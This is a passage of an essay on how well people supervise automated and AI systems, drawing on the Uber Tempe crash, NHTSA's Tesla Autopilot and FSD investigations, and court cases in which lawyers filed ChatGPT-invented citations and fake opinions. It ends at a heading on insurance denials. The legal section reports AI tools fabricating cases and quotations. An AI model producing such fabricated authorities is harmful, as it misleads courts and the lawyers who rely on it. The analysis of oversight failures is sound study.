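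Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, but none whose only job was the safety of road testing. The division had no safety plan and no operational safety department, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. It had a technical team for system safety, but no process for asking whether one tired person on a familiar loop could do what the software's design required. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

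### The ranking of causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little about their complacency. It also found that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed.

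Marc Green, an expert witness who writes about human error, thinks the NTSB's own analysis contradicts this ranking. The board had concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation and that Vasquez's distraction was a typical effect of complacency. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green asks who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the death. By that test, the main causes were Uber, which had months to design a safer procedure, and Herzberg, who could have waited for the car to pass. He suspects the NTSB simply chose the human action closest in time to the crash. If so, he argues, it applied the rule inconsistently, because Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close in time.

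Green's other objection is that an attentive operator would probably have hit Herzberg too. The NTSB had calculated that the car could have stopped in time if the operator had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a bend in the road, when Herzberg was already in the neighbouring lane. Green replies that Herzberg was wearing dark clothes, approached from the side at night and did something no driver expects. He adds that people who supervise reliable automation react slowly, citing research suggesting that they may need as long as seven seconds to take over after an alert.

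Green's conclusion that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome" is too strong. An alert driver would probably at least have braked and hit Herzberg more slowly. The car's video shows her only about two seconds before impact, which would have left almost no time to react, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much better lit than the video suggests. A police officer driving the car could see a colleague in similar clothing from 637 feet away, though he was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look.

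The ranking also has a better defence than closeness in time. Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones, and her training had covered jaywalkers. Attention drifts involuntarily on a dull road, but playing a television show for a whole trip is a choice. Police called the crash "entirely avoidable", as Insurance Journal (2019) reports. Green would answer that Vasquez had learned from 72 uneventful laps that the choice was safe, and Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, said much the same in a statement attached to the final report. Both points can be true, since she broke a rule that Uber had good reason to expect people to break.

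If the aim is to prevent another death, Green has the better argument. Replacing Vasquez with a more disciplined operator would have made one car safer, while changing the software, the staffing or the camera checks would have protected people near all 40 cars. The NTSB's recommendations support this view, since all six went to institutions: the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials, and Uber.

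### How the prosecutions ended

Prosecutors reached their decision about Uber first. The county attorney for the Tempe area had worked with the company before, so the case went to Sheila Polk, the attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office gave no further explanation. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Meyer (2019).

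Polk returned the case to the original county, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. The felony carries at least one year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, and questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation.

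The operator was therefore the only person the courts punished. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term only partly fits Vasquez, because she had no say in the braking rules or the staffing but did control whether she used her phone.

### What the crash can show about tool AI

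We can learn little from the Tempe crash about how often a doctor would catch a bad prescription before approving it, because Uber's operator was supervising a car as it drove itself. The NTSB estimated that even an attentive operator would have had only two to four seconds to react.

A single crash also cannot show how often operators catch the system's errors. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while supervising the cars, and the fleet had no earlier fatal crash in Tempe. Operators may have caught many errors that were never investigated, and the NTSB's reports do not count them. Uber had data on when its operators took over, but it had apparently never measured the reliability of the human check on which it based its design.

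The developer of an AI tool could make the same decision when a person must approve each output. Suppose a prescribing assistant blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, and doctors complain that it often blocks doses they have good reasons to give. The developer might remove the limit, reasoning that a doctor reads every draft anyway. Doctors would notice and welcome the drop in false alarms. But only the doctor could then catch the overdoses the limit used to stop, and doctors may be catching fewer errors because the drafts are usually right. Uber likewise restricted automatic braking to reduce false alarms and relied on the operator instead, and it also removed the second person from the car and left the camera footage unwatched.

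The crash also shows how a system's design can leave its operator without useful information, even when nobody intends to deceive her. For more than four seconds, Uber's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, a sign that it had not identified what was in the road. The driver might have slowed down if she had known this, but the software was not designed to show her. The designers of a drafting assistant could give a doctor the same kind of sign by showing when its answer changes from one run to the next.

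## Tesla Autopilot and supervised Full Self-Driving

Uber trained and paid its operators to watch the road, and Tesla gives much the same job to anyone who buys one of its cars. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed, and slows it down behind other traffic. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can also change lanes and respond to traffic signals. Both systems belong to the supervision arrangement, as Uber's test cars did.

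Tesla classifies both systems as Level 2 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering society, which means they steer, accelerate and brake but the driver remains fully responsible. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla requires a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes the driver's duty similarly in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), and adds that it includes obeying traffic laws. The driver is therefore responsible if FSD runs a red light.

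### How the car checks the driver

Older Teslas checked whether drivers were paying attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. But a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and InsideEVs reports that an orange jammed into the wheel could defeat the check.

Tesla added camera-based driver monitoring in May 2021, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Additional Tesla Autopilot Information* (2022). The camera sits above the rear-view mirror and, Tesla says, can detect an inattentive driver and sound an alert. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that NHTSA then asked Tesla for evidence to support how long it let drivers keep their hands off the wheel before warning them. Any such interval depends on an assumption about how long a driver can safely look away. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1,000 feet in ten seconds.

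### What the crash investigations found

The NTSB began examining fatal Autopilot crashes in 2016, when a Model S in Williston, Florida, drove into a truck crossing the highway. In 2018 a Model X in Mountain View, California, steered itself into a highway barrier while its driver was probably playing a phone game. The board found that both drivers had relied too much on Autopilot, and that Tesla's design had contributed by letting them stop paying attention.

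NHTSA opened its own investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles, and closed it in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to the closing document, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 were of three types:

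- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.
- In 145, the car left the road on a slippery surface.
- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of them, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, and it published the results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024):

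| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

NHTSA judges these crashes by the standard of an attentive driver, and Green's objection to the Tempe findings applies here too. If people who supervise reliable automation need as long as seven seconds to take over, only the 19 crashes in the top row, and some of the 40 below them, were clearly avoidable. But this objection does not help Tesla much, because if ordinary supervisors need that long, the design relied on them for a check they could not carry out.

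NHTSA found that the drivers in these crashes had also met the attention criteria Tesla used before the recall. According to Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023), in nine of 11 crashes the agency had studied by 2022, the car gave no alert until the last minute, and in four it gave no visual or chime alert at all during the final use of Autopilot.

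Drivers could also switch off Autopilot's steering by accident. If they turned the wheel hard enough, or often enough, the automatic steering stopped but the cruise control kept the car at speed. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the crash followed within five seconds. Competing systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane-keeping automatically, while Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off. NHTSA warned that this design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

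It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak attention checks with a system that drivers could use with few restrictions. The evidence is strong, but like the Tempe reports it comes only from crashes, so it can't be used to calculate how often drivers catch the system's errors.

### The recall and the inquiry into the fix

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads. In its filing it accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". A software update made five changes, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

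- Attention warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y.
- The car monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on.
- It also became stricter when approaching traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
- Drivers whom the system had forced out of Autopilot three or five times, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera, lost it for a week.
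- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With this setting, steering by hand also switched off the cruise control, and the car slowed down noticeably.

According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8% of recalled cars have the update, but it is less clear whether the update worked. On the day NHTSA closed the first investigation, it opened another, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), because it had already found 20 crashes in cars with the update installed, none with reported injuries.

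| Crash type | Before the recall | With the fix installed |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Left a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Steering switched off by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of crashes barely changed, although 20 crashes are too few to rule out a real shift. NHTSA counted about 17 crashes of these types a month in the year to August 2023, and only 20 in total in the first four and a half months after the recall. The fix did not end these crashes, and it is unclear whether it made them rarer, because the later count was preliminary and cars received the update gradually.

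NHTSA's engineers found that, with the cabin camera covered, the update made no difference to when the warnings began. The single-pull setting, meant to stop drivers from switching off the steering without realizing it, was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could turn it on or off while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

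### Full Self-Driving and the time to react

With Autopilot, NHTSA mostly asked why drivers had missed hazards that were visible for several seconds. FSD also makes decisions at junctions, and the agency is asking whether an attentive driver has time to stop a mistake there.

NHTSA opened this probe on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars. It had 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In most of the reports, cars drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Some cars stopped at the red light and then drove through it. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted on it.

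A driver who sees the car stop at a red light has good reason to think it has recognised the light. If the car then pulls out, the driver must notice, decide it is a mistake, and brake before reaching the crossing traffic. NHTSA is examining whether such unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision", and some reports describe lane changes with little notice or opportunity to intervene. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then the agency had 62 complaints. CBT News reports that Tesla got an extension to 23 February 2026 to respond. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding, and Claims Journal still listed the probe among the agency's actions on Tesla in September 2026.

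A separate investigation, which is further along, concerns sun glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras on which FSD relies entirely. The system is supposed to detect when this happens and warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step that can lead to a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

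A driver can sometimes see the glare too and take over without a warning. But glare that blinds a camera may not bother a person, and the driver cannot tell what the camera is missing. As in Tempe, the operator lacked information that only the system could have provided.

### The Benavides verdict

Tesla has usually argued in court that the driver was to blame. That defence succeeded in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The next case involved people outside the car, who had not agreed to supervise the system.

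On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him. McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, according to CBT News.

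In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for an Autopilot crash, leaving the driver with about two thirds of the blame. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports total compensatory damages of about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

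The plaintiffs had argued that the car lacked three features:

- a block on using Autopilot on roads like that one
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

In a brief supporting Tesla's appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups reply that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They point out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system. They also argue that if cars braked for objects outside the lane, they would stop for threats that aren't there and risk rear-end collisions. A similar worry led Uber to limit its test car's automatic braking.

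The accelerator is the strongest of these points. A driver who is pressing it has taken over part of the driving, so it is hard to see how better automatic braking would have been enough. The point is weaker against the other two features, which would have acted earlier. According to Electrek, McGee believed that Autopilot would prevent a crash. If it had been unavailable on that road, he might not have taken his eyes off the road. Tesla did not begin using the cabin camera to monitor drivers until two years later, and Florida law judges a design by what was known when the car was made. The appeal will probably depend partly on whether it was reasonable to expect such a camera in 2019.

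Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in summer 2026. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked that court to overturn the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

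Outsiders need records to judge how well a person supervised an AI tool, and the company usually holds those records. In October 2025, the judge in this case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

### Sleeping drivers and Tesla's safety record

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary to demand action on drivers who fall asleep. He cited an NBC News report that found 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats that hide their eyes.

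The 43 clips don't measure how common the problem is among the millions of these cars on the road, and some of the clips may be staged. But if even a few are real, the car can keep driving with nobody checking it, more than two years after a recall meant to keep drivers attentive.

Tesla responds to such criticism by saying that FSD is far safer than human driving. That could be true even if many drivers supervise badly, but the comparison is difficult. NHTSA notes that Tesla's published crash rates typically count only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that only 18% of crashes reported to US police in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes in other cars would make Tesla's fleet look more than five times safer even if the two were equally safe. Road type also affects the comparison, because Autopilot is designed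 mainly for highways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's FSD statistics misleading and incomplete, citing a Reuters investigation. Crash counts can also be biased against Tesla, because its cars report many severe crashes automatically, while most rivals wait for customers to complain. Tesla's crashes are therefore more likely to reach regulators. For this reason, NHTSA did not rely on simple counts when it compared manufacturers, although it thought better reporting explained only part of the difference between Tesla and its rivals.

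Even a fair comparison would measure the car and driver together, as the Swedish trial did for radiologists and AI, so it would not show how many of FSD's errors drivers catch.

Early accounts of a crash can also blame the wrong party. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla drove into a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had passed out while the system was driving, according to The Next Web. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) found that FSD was engaged but that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. Covering Katy reports that prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter. Some headline writers took the NTSB's finding to mean that the software was not at fault, but the report is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the cause.

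Drivers can supervise the software only if they can override it, but in Katy the driver's override also took the car out of the software's control. Drivers need to be able to accelerate to escape danger, but designers cannot assume that a driver's intervention makes the system safer.

Police in New Jersey said the driver lost control in a fatal crash in August 2026. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla had told federal regulators that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged". This does not show that the software caused the crash, because the reporting rule covers any use within 30 seconds of impact. Tesla redacts much of what it files, so outsiders cannot tell whether the driver or the software was steering.

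### A car with no controls

Tesla put a small number of driverless Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The cars have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger who sees one heading for a red light cannot brake, and Tesla cannot argue afterwards that the passenger should have braked.

NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. US carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how much Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

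That audit is mainly about the vehicle's certification, not how well the software drives. In October 2026 NHTSA was also reviewing a petition accusing Tesla's Robotaxis of speeding in active school zones (Lambert 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). If a supervised Tesla speeds past a school, the regulator can ask why its driver did not slow down, but for a Cybercab it can only ask Tesla.

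## Lawyers who file citations invented by AI

A lawyer, or a person acting without one, must sign every filing in a US court. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports the filing. If a chatbot drafts the brief, the signer is still responsible for every case it cites. Court filings therefore test whether a clear legal duty is enough to make human checking of AI output effective.

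### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. When Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case in 2023, his lawyers replied with a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca appeared instead. Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* explains that Schwartz kept drafting the briefs and doing all the substantive work.

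Avianca's lawyers questioned whether the cases cited by Mata's lawyers existed. According to Damien Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases*, Mata's lawyers stood by the cases and gave the court supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel (2023) wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper. He punished the lawyers for failing as gatekeepers and then defending the fake cases.

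The programmer Simon Willison had expected the publicity to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison 2025).

### The count and what it misses

Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started his database of hallucinations (material that an AI has made up) in legal filings in April 2025. It listed 206 cases that July (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools for the fall and does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

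Some of the fall is probably due to the delay in finding cases. On 17 May 2026 the database listed 1,455 cases. Based on the November figures, and assuming the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, courts had decided about 1,630 by then, so Charlotin seems to have found about 175 of them later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the entries in October and counted 885 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. The lawyers' cases are the better test of a legal duty, because people without a lawyer often do not know that a chatbot can invent cases and cannot use the commercial databases, as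 *Who Checks the Citations* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out.

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that an opponent spotted but the judge never mentioned. It includes cases that ended with a warning, and only 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries record a professional sanction. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to search.

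### Three decisions from 2026

In February the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ordered Heather Hersh, a Dallas lawyer, to pay $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. Her firm was fighting an earlier sanction for a poorly researched complaint. The Fifth Circuit (2026) found that she had used AI to draft much or all of her reply brief, had not verified it, and had not been forthcoming when the court asked. Legal Newsline reports that she first denied using AI and then said she had used it only to clean up her prose. The court wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility.

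In June the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It too said that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing.

These penalties depend on what the lawyers did after they were caught, as well as on their failure to check the citations. Because a prompt apology reduces the penalty, lawyers have a good reason to confess quickly but less reason to check citations before filing.

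The Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Leiske v. Kidd* on 13 November. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a lawyer in the case learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. His correction deleted the quotation marks but still misdescribed what the cited cases had decided. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had a policy on AI and had trained over 200 of its staff. The court did not sanction the firm, but the lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself.

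He almost certainly knew the risk, but like the physicians who followed bad advice after a 20-hour course on AI, he did not check the AI's output. Even when he knew where the errors were, he did the quick part of the correction and skipped the reading.

### Why an easy check fails

A US case citation gives the location of a decision. "15 F.3d 1338" means page 1338 of volume 15 in a series of federal appeal decisions, where *Cinel v. Connick* appears. In an example that Liu and colleagues constructed, the same number follows the name *Boone v. Vinson*. Anyone who looks it up sees the mismatch at once. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free online tool that looks up one citation at a time. Few human checks have better conditions, because the reviewer needs no special judgment and the evidence comes from outside the AI system.

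Nothing about a fake citation prompts a lawyer to check it, however. The doctors in the simulated ward could recognize an extreme dose, but an invented citation has the same form as a real one, and most of the citations around it are real. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the earliest models were fake, compared with 1.23% from the best version from 2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They tested no models from 2026, so the rise may not have lasted.

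In a brief with 20 citations, the chance of at least one fake is 22% at the lowest of those rates and 74% at GPT-5.1's, assuming the errors are independent. Spot checks help little, because if one of the 20 is fake, a lawyer who checks five at random has only a 25% chance of catching it. The newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a lawyer is less likely to know them by heart.

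Lawyers often tell courts that they had no time to check their citations. Looking up a case takes a minute or two, but reading the decision to see whether it supports the argument may take ten. For 20 citations, that is more than three hours, a large part of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

Handing work between colleagues makes it easier to skip checking citations, as in Mata's case, because each lawyer can assume that someone else has looked up the cases. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a brief with fake authorities that involved three lawyers in a Delaware federal court. The judge found that all three had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, though he took responsibility for it.

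Some lawyers also misjudge the tool. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early cases often said they had thought of ChatGPT as something like Westlaw, a commercial database of real decisions. Ethics guidance since 2024 has made that excuse hard to use. Products built for lawyers can mislead them more subtly. *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026) cites a test in which commercial research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. In *United States v. Farris*, the lawyer admitted using Westlaw's own AI assistant, CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit wrote in April 2026 that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

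The errors are also shifting to kinds that cannot be found by checking whether a cited authority exists. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes". Finding these errors requires reading the decision.

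Courts have a safeguard that hospitals lack, because an opponent gains by finding the mistake. Avianca's lawyers found the fake citations in Mata's brief, and the plaintiff's counsel in a New York foreclosure appeal found six. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the other side's later papers in that appeal contained more, 23 in all. But both the opponent and the judge may miss them. Charlotin's entry for a California appeal, *H.C. v. Contreras*, lists both a lawyer and a judge as having relied on invented material, and the appeal court reversed the judgment.

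### How often lawyers do check

A lawyer who looks up a fake citation and deletes it before filing leaves no record. The database therefore contains only failures of the human check, so it cannot be used to calculate how often lawyers catch fake citations.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* gives a rough rate of one case in 41,000 lawsuits, based on about 955 documented US cases and roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023. Clio, which sells software to law firms, concedes that the true number of fakes is almost certainly higher. The denominator is also far too large, because it includes every lawsuit in which nobody used AI or nobody filed a brief.

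Counting only AI-drafted documents would be better but is hard. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But a detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. *The New Pro Se* (2026) used writing style to study complaints in federal court and found a net increase of 9.8% in those that resembled AI text. Both studies looked at complaints, which mostly set out facts and cite little case law.

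Surveys suggest that use among lawyers is much higher. Hicks cites one from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work. If qualified lawyers use it at close to that rate, 361 US cases in nine months is a small number, even if many fakes went unnoticed. Most AI-assisted briefs probably reached the court without an invented case. In some, lawyers checked the citations, and in others the tool invented none, but there isn't enough evidence to tell how many of each there were.

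An audit would cost less than most research on this subject because briefs are public records. Researchers could draw a random sample and look up every citation. Liu and colleagues' checking software found more than ten citation mistakes by human authors in briefs from before 2022, so auditing older briefs the same way could show how often lawyers erred without AI. An audit would count only the fake citations that reached a court. To measure how many fakes lawyers catch before filing, a firm would have to compare its drafts with its filings or plant errors in the drafts.

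### Sanctions, certificates, software and vendors

Courts have mostly relied on sanctions. Cases involving lawyers have increased since *Mata*, but so has lawyers' use of AI, so the increase does not prove that sanctions fail. Still, the typical penalty is modest: Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the 158 US lawyer entries with a dollar figure, and a maximum of $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Courts are also inconsistent. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while Judge Hamilton dissented and wanted sanctions.

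A heavier fine won't deter a lawyer who sincerely believes the brief is right, unless it persuades lawyers to look up every citation as a habit, even in briefs they trust. Paying the people who find the fake citations may do more. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a case in which a New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Such an award gives opposing lawyers a reason to check citations, so a lawyer filing a brief has more reason to expect that they will be checked.

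Some courts want a statement with each filing. Disclosing the use of AI doesn't show whether a lawyer checked the citations, and nearly all lawyers will soon have to disclose it. A certificate of verification addresses the checking more directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a new state court rule under which filers must verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately, and Texas has proposed something similar. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule but declined to adopt one. Clio correctly argues that lawyers already have this duty, whether a typist, a junior colleague or an AI made the mistake, so a certificate's only advantage is to remind them of it when they sign. Once it becomes a standard paragraph in every brief, lawyers may sign it as automatically as doctors dismiss alerts.

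Software can take over part of the check. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave GPT-5 a set of search tools to find them:

| Error | How a person would find it | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation | Over 80% |
| The number belongs to another case | Look up the citation | Over 80% |
| The page reference is wrong | Open the decision at that page | 52.8% |
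| The quotation is inaccurate | Search the decision for the words | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the point | Read the decision | 83.2% |

Only 40.8% of GPT-5's warnings were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, was right in 76.1% of its warnings but found 62.8% of the errors, fewer than GPT-5 did. About a quarter of the citations in the full set were false. In a real brief with far fewer errors, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms, as with drug-safety alerts.

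A database lookup is enough to catch citations to cases that do not exist, and a court could run one on every brief as it arrives. But the court could not safely reject a brief because a citation had no match, since the free databases have gaps. Liu and colleagues' test set contained 132 correct citations that the free database could not match. The court could ask the filer for a copy of the decision, but the copy would have to come from an official source, because the lawyers in Mata supplied copies of the invented decisions.

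Software has a harder time judging whether a real case supports the argument. Demir gave ten AI models passages in which a court cites a case, along with several descriptions of what that case decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, none of the descriptions was right, and the models had the option of answering that none was. The six chat models still chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those passages. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, did so in 30%, but it also rejected every description in 26% of the passages that did have a right answer. Accepting the best chat model's answer only when a probability model agreed halved the number of wrong citations. A person would then read the passages where the models disagreed.

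Vendors could do some of this before a lawyer sees the draft, by linking each citation to the decision itself and publishing independently measured error rates. A judge sanctioning a lawyer cannot order the vendor to do so, because the vendor did not sign the filing. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* treats AI-generated falsehoods as a foreseeable engineering risk, which is an argument for making developers share the liability. But court records usually don't identify the developer. In 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries that Vaquill counted, the AI tool is listed only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

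## Insurance denials signed by doctors in seconds

A lawyer who cites an invented case risks a penalty if the opponent finds it. A health insurer that wrongly refuses a claim usually keeps the money unless the patient appeals, so it has much less reason to want the mistake found.

US insurers refuse claims before, during or after treatment. Some refusals are administrative, such as those for a wrong code, and software can handle them alone. Others are medical, meaning the insurer has decided that the care was not necessary. A claim form carries codes for the diagnosis and the procedure but little about the patient, so somebody usually has to read the patient's file to judge whether the care was necessary. Laws and regulations in many states therefore require one of the insurer's own doctors, called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators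 told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, review coverage policies and use their expertise.

Often, software or a nurse can approve a claim, but only a doctor can deny it. This is a sensible place for a safeguard, because a wrong denial is what hurts the patient. It also means nearly all the work of careful checking falls on denials, which save the insurer money.

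### Cigna's PxDx system

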